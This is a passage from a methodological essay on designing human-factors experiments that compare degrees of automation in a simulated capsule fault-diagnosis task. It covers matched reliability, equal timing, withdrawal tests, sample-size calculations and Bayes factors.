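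Matching case by case prevents this. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared an aid that was 90 percent reliable with one that was 65 percent reliable, and kept 90 of the 120 trials identical, the most that a 25-point gap allows. An experiment on the degree of automation (DOA) has no reason to vary reliability, so it can match every case. All six aids would be right about the same 18 faults and wrong about the same remaining one, which makes them about 95 percent reliable. According to research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid may be worse than none if its reliability is below 70 to 75 percent, and these aids would be well above that.

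The critical case needs the most care. Suppose an oxygen valve is blocked, and every aid offers a leaking valve and a faulty sensor as the two candidates. Both are wrong, and neither one's repair would fix a blocked valve, so a wrong diagnosis can't lead to the right action by luck. Three readings contradict both candidates, and every operator can open each one with a single click. As in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the simulation stops as soon as the operator sends a repair order or rejects the advice, so no group gets extra time to watch the effects of a wrong repair.

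An operator given two candidates must check some readings to choose between them, and may find that neither fits. These are effects of the lower level of automation, so the experimenter should not try to remove them.

This case leaves out some realistic errors. A real aid might often list the right fault but mark the other one, which can happen only at the higher level. Real operators can also notice a wrong repair and reverse it. The experiment may also understate the harm from the executing aids. People with such an aid tended to skip checks that required operating the controls, but the check here needs only readings.

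It also matters which part of the aid fails. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, gave 192 people air traffic automation that failed once. Some had an aid that highlighted possible conflicts, some had one that resolved conflicts, and some had both. When only the resolving part failed, people with both noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with the resolving aid alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. When the highlighting failed too, the miss rate was 15 points higher with both aids than with the resolving aid alone, and 42 points higher with only the highlighting.

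The last result is the opposite of the lumberjack effect, because people did worse when the less automated aid failed. Griffiths and colleagues had found that people with a similar highlighting aid resolved missed conflicts faster than people with a resolving aid. The number of failures may explain the disagreement, since people had a chance to learn from six failures, but not from one, that an unmarked pair of aircraft could be dangerous.

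In the capsule, the error would start in the diagnosis for all six aids and pass into the plan and the repair. This keeps the failure the same across aids but excludes errors that can arise only in the later stages, such as a bad plan for a correctly diagnosed fault. Measuring those errors would take a separate experiment.

### The same information and the same clock

The diagnosing aids don't show a repair plan, so a reference card on every screen could list the symptoms and repairs for all nine faults. The recommending aids would then differ from the diagnosing aids only in picking out the relevant plans. A designer selling a recommending aid would probably remove the card to save space, so this control makes the display less realistic.

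In the capsule study, the executing group could start a repair with one click, while the others had to use a menu. In the new experiment, alarms would come at the same times for everyone, and no repair would begin until at least 40 seconds after the alarm, however early the operator sent the order. People with the diagnosing aid took 28 seconds on average, so most people could finish a check without delaying the repair, and nobody would face a veto deadline.

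This control reduces realism more than the card does. Saving time is a main reason for buying an aid, and people who gain nothing by hurrying will probably check more than they would in a plant. The experiment might therefore find fewer commission errors with every aid.

The executing aids also free the operator during the 60-second repair. Everyone would have the same side tasks at the same fixed rate, and would be told that when nothing is due, they may look at any reading or rest but may not use a phone. This removes differences in what operators are allowed to do, although on a long night shift they would find other distractions.

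Experimenters shouldn't assume that people use freed time well. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), automation lowered workload and made people feel less engaged, but they did no better on the tasks it left to them. The simulator should record what people look at during the freed time and leave them free to use it as they choose.

### Wrong advice for some, withdrawal for others

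In the capsule study, people lost their aid soon after it gave a wrong diagnosis, and those who caught the error may have been more alert by then than those who missed it. One failure can affect behaviour for a long time. In the second experiment, people who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start checked 97.4 percent of the necessary readings over the rest of the session, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, even though their trust in the aid gradually recovered.

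Randomly assigning each person to either wrong advice or withdrawal would prevent this carry-over. In the withdrawal group, the aid would disappear without warning when an alarm sounds, and the oxygen level and cabin pressure would be reset to the same values for everyone. Without the reset, people who had used an executing aid might start with a steadier plant because their aid had controlled it better. The sudden loss would also test situation awareness (SA) more directly than a withdrawal after a rest break. However, this design would not test what happens when an aid stops halfway through a repair, as real aids can. An operator who has left the repair to the machine may be least prepared at that point.

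The failure has to come after the same number of successes in every group. *How Can I Trust You?* describes earlier studies with differing results on whether early or late failures damage trust more, so timing could matter in either direction. Every group also needs the same description of its aid's reliability. In the 2023 experiment by Bowden and colleagues, the automation missed one conflict, and people detected the miss better when the instructions had led them to expect low reliability at that time.

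### Watching without controlling

People with an executing aid make fewer decisions than manual operators and may also look at different readings, so if they recover badly after losing the aid, either difference could be the cause. A group of observers would help to separate the two. Each would watch a recording of one manual operator's session, seeing the same readings and orders at the same times, while doing the usual side tasks. The operator and the observer would then each face the same new fault alone, starting from the same plant state.

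Suppose manual operators find the fault in 40 seconds on average, observers in 52 and people who had used an executing aid in 55. Operators and observers saw the same information, so the 12-second gap between them must come from having been in control. The observers were only 3 seconds faster than the aid users. If the observers took 42 seconds instead, being in control would explain only 2 of the 15 seconds between operators and aid users, and a difference in what they had seen would better explain the rest.

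The comparison is imperfect because being in control includes choosing what to look at. An observer who suspects a leak can't open the reading that would confirm it. Observers also get no practice at steadying the oxygen by hand, so the comparison is better for studying how people find faults than how they control the plant. They may also get bored, so the experimenter should tell them that they will have to take over at some point.

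Half of the observers could also enter their own diagnosis before the recording shows the operator's order. They would make decisions without controlling anything, which would test Endsley and Kiris's idea about passive processing more directly. No plant employs people to watch recordings this way, so the observers can help explain a difference between aids but can't show how large it would be in a real plant.

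### Baselines and checks

Everyone would work by hand in the first block, which would show whether the groups began with similar skill. One group would continue by hand throughout, which would show how much people improve through practice alone and whether they can solve the critical fault without an aid. Any test for a trend across the six aids should exclude this manual group, to avoid the problem that manual groups caused in the meta-analysis. The three middle blocks would provide the measure of routine performance that Wickens and colleagues found missing from the nuclear experiment.

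A separate skills test would make the baseline more precise. Participants in Griffiths and colleagues' 2025 experiment judged 560 pairs of aircraft by hand before their main task, with each pair shown for 3.5 seconds. A similar test of fault-finding would let researchers adjust for differences in ability. But it would also give people extra manual practice, which could hide some of the skill loss the experiment is meant to measure.

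Manipulation checks test whether the conditions differed as intended. Experimenters should be able to confirm from the logs that people with an executing aid rarely controlled the plant by hand during repairs, and that every group had equal access to the readings. After the critical fault, participants would answer a short questionnaire about what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and what those readings showed. Asking earlier might remind them that the aid could be wrong.

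People who ignored their aid should stay in the main analysis. Suppose more people ignore the recommending aid than the executing aid, and those who do are mostly the best at finding faults. Dropping them would leave the recommending group less skilled on average than the executing group, and random assignment would no longer make the groups comparable.

### How many people a single failure needs

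Each person can experience a first failure only once, because afterwards they know that an aid can be wrong. The experimenter therefore has to compare separate groups of people, each using a different aid. For commission errors, each person provides a single yes-or-no observation.

In the capsule study, 36 percent of people followed the executing aid's wrong diagnosis and 50 percent followed the recommending aid's. To detect a difference between two such rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80 percent power at the two-sided 5 percent level, each group needs approximately

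n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 36 and 50 percent,

n = 7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.25) / 0.0196 ≈ 192,

or about 190 per group. With the original 14 per group, the chance of detecting a true difference of this size was only about 12 percent.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
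|---|---|
| 50% against 30% | 90 |
| 50% against 36% | 192 |
| 20% against 14.4% | 708 |
| Half a standard deviation in recovery time | 63 |

The third row has the same proportional reduction as the second, but starts from the 20 percent error rate that Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment among people who had never seen the aid fail. Training that makes errors rarer therefore makes differences between aids harder to detect. Measuring recovery time requires far fewer people, because it provides more information than a yes-or-no measure.

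Testing two levels at each of the three stages doesn't have to take more people. With 96 people for each of the six aids, each stage has 192 people and each level has 288. The total is 576, the same as for three aids with 192 people each. This works if adding a stage has about the same effect at both levels. Testing whether the effect of a stage differs between levels by 14 points would take about 384 people per aid, four times as many.

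The withdrawal test could use another 32 people per aid, or 64 per stage. With 64 manual operators and 64 observers, the whole experiment would need 896 people. Manzey and colleagues paid each participant €70 for two sessions of four and a half hours each. At that rate, the fees would total about €63,000, and participants would spend roughly 8,000 hours in the experiment. Several laboratories would probably have to share the work.

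Repeating the failure would take fewer resources. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* repeatedly tested drivers with failures that varied in how soon the car would leave the road. It used a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate differences between drivers and variation within each driver together. Varying the severity makes it harder for drivers to practise one fixed response. But they soon learn that the automation can fail, so this method measures how drivers respond when they know a failure is possible and can't replace the test of a first failure.

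### Evidence for no difference

Even a large experiment may find no significant difference, and a p-value can't show whether the effect is absent or the data are too weak to detect it. In his 2024 commentary on the nuclear dispute, Loft argued that researchers should use Bayes factors to tell these apart, and also calculate them for the existing studies of professionals. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. On the scale Loft cites, a factor above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate and above 10 strong.

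The same two capsule groups, with five and seven commission errors among 14 people each, can serve as an example. One hypothesis is that both groups share a single error rate, and the other is that each group has its own. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely beforehand, the probabilities of these results are

shared rate: C(14,5) × C(14,7) / [29 × C(28,12)] ≈ 0.0078

separate rates: 1/15 × 1/15 ≈ 0.0044,

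where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The Bayes factor is 0.0078/0.0044, or about 1.75 in favour of no difference. This falls short even of weak evidence, so the study says almost nothing about whether the two aids differ. If 190 people in each group produced identical error rates of 43 percent, the factor would be about 8.

But the factor of 8 depends on which differences the researcher considered plausible beforehand. Suppose that under the second hypothesis the differences are instead modest, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Identical rates would then give a factor of only about 2.2, because an experiment of this size often can't tell a small difference from none. Skraaning and Jamieson warned in their reply to Loft that such subjective starting assumptions can make the results ambiguous.

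Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing their assumptions before they collect data and reporting the Bayes factor under several alternatives. They should also report the range of differences consistent with the data. In the example with 190 people per group, the 95 percent interval would run from 10 points in favour of one aid to 10 points in favour of the other. A plant manager may find that interval more useful than either Bayes factor.

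Weak Bayes factors are also easy to overstate. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a Bayes factor of 5.14 in favor of equal false-alarm rates with and without automated cues, which is moderate evidence. But it states that false-alarm rates "did not differ" between two sessions based on a weak factor of 2.95.

### Failures that people can anticipate

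Loft also criticised the common practice, which he has followed himself, of making automation fail a fixed number of times at random points. People can then learn only how often it fails. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes an experiment in which the automation classified exactly six of eight vessels correctly in each of the last ten trials. Someone who had noticed this pattern and found two errors could have trusted the other six answers. In the aviation and defence settings that Loft has observed, reliability depends on the circumstances, and experienced operators learn when to be careful.

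He also wants more experiments with a single, rare failure, and admits that this conflicts somewhat with his first point. If an aid fails only once, people can't learn from experience in which situations it tends to fail. Instructions can provide that information instead, as in the 2023 experiment by Bowden and colleagues. Training for the capsule could explain that the aid is less dependable when two subsystems are disturbed at once, and every group would then get the one wrong diagnosis in that situation.

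This makes the failure less arbitrary, but a rule learned in training is a poor substitute for years of experience. The rule would also make the error easier to anticipate, so fewer people might follow the wrong diagnosis and the experiment would need more participants. Experimenters who want to study a complete surprise should leave the rule out for everyone.

### A system nobody would build

An engineer could fairly object that nobody would build these aids, because they delay repairs for no technical reason, show diagnoses they have rejected, and never introduce an error in the recommendation or the repair. The experiment can show whether giving more of the job to a machine harms people's response to a failure when the other differences are absent, but it can't predict how a commercial aid would perform. If the experiment finds no such harm, a designer who finds harm in a real aid has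 reason to look at the display, the time pressure or the aid's own errors before giving up the automation.

A stronger version of the objection is that these effects may not add up. More automation might be harmless when people have time to check and dangerous when they are in a hurry, so an experiment that always gives them time would be falsely reassuring. The experimenter should therefore relax the controls one at a time with new participants, perhaps removing the 40-second delay first, then the reference card, and finally letting the later stages make their own errors. If the harm appeared only after the delay was gone, time pressure would be part of the explanation. The last version would be close to a commercial aid, and comparing such aids would give a buyer the total effect.

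Even the strictest version should leave some variables free to vary, including how many readings people check, how closely they attend to them, what they know about the plant, how busy they feel, how much they trust the aid and how much hands-on practice they get from their share of the work. These are possible mediators, and forcing them to be equal could remove the harm the experiment is meant to detect. For example, if the simulator made everyone study and report every necessary reading before sending an order, all six aids might look equally safe.

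To test whether one of these variables explains the effect, the experimenter should vary it at random among people who use the same aid. For example, half of those with an executing aid could do six manual repairs between blocks while the other half spend the same time on an unrelated task. If the group that did the repairs controlled the oxygen better after the aid was withdrawn, lost practice would explain at least part of the harm.
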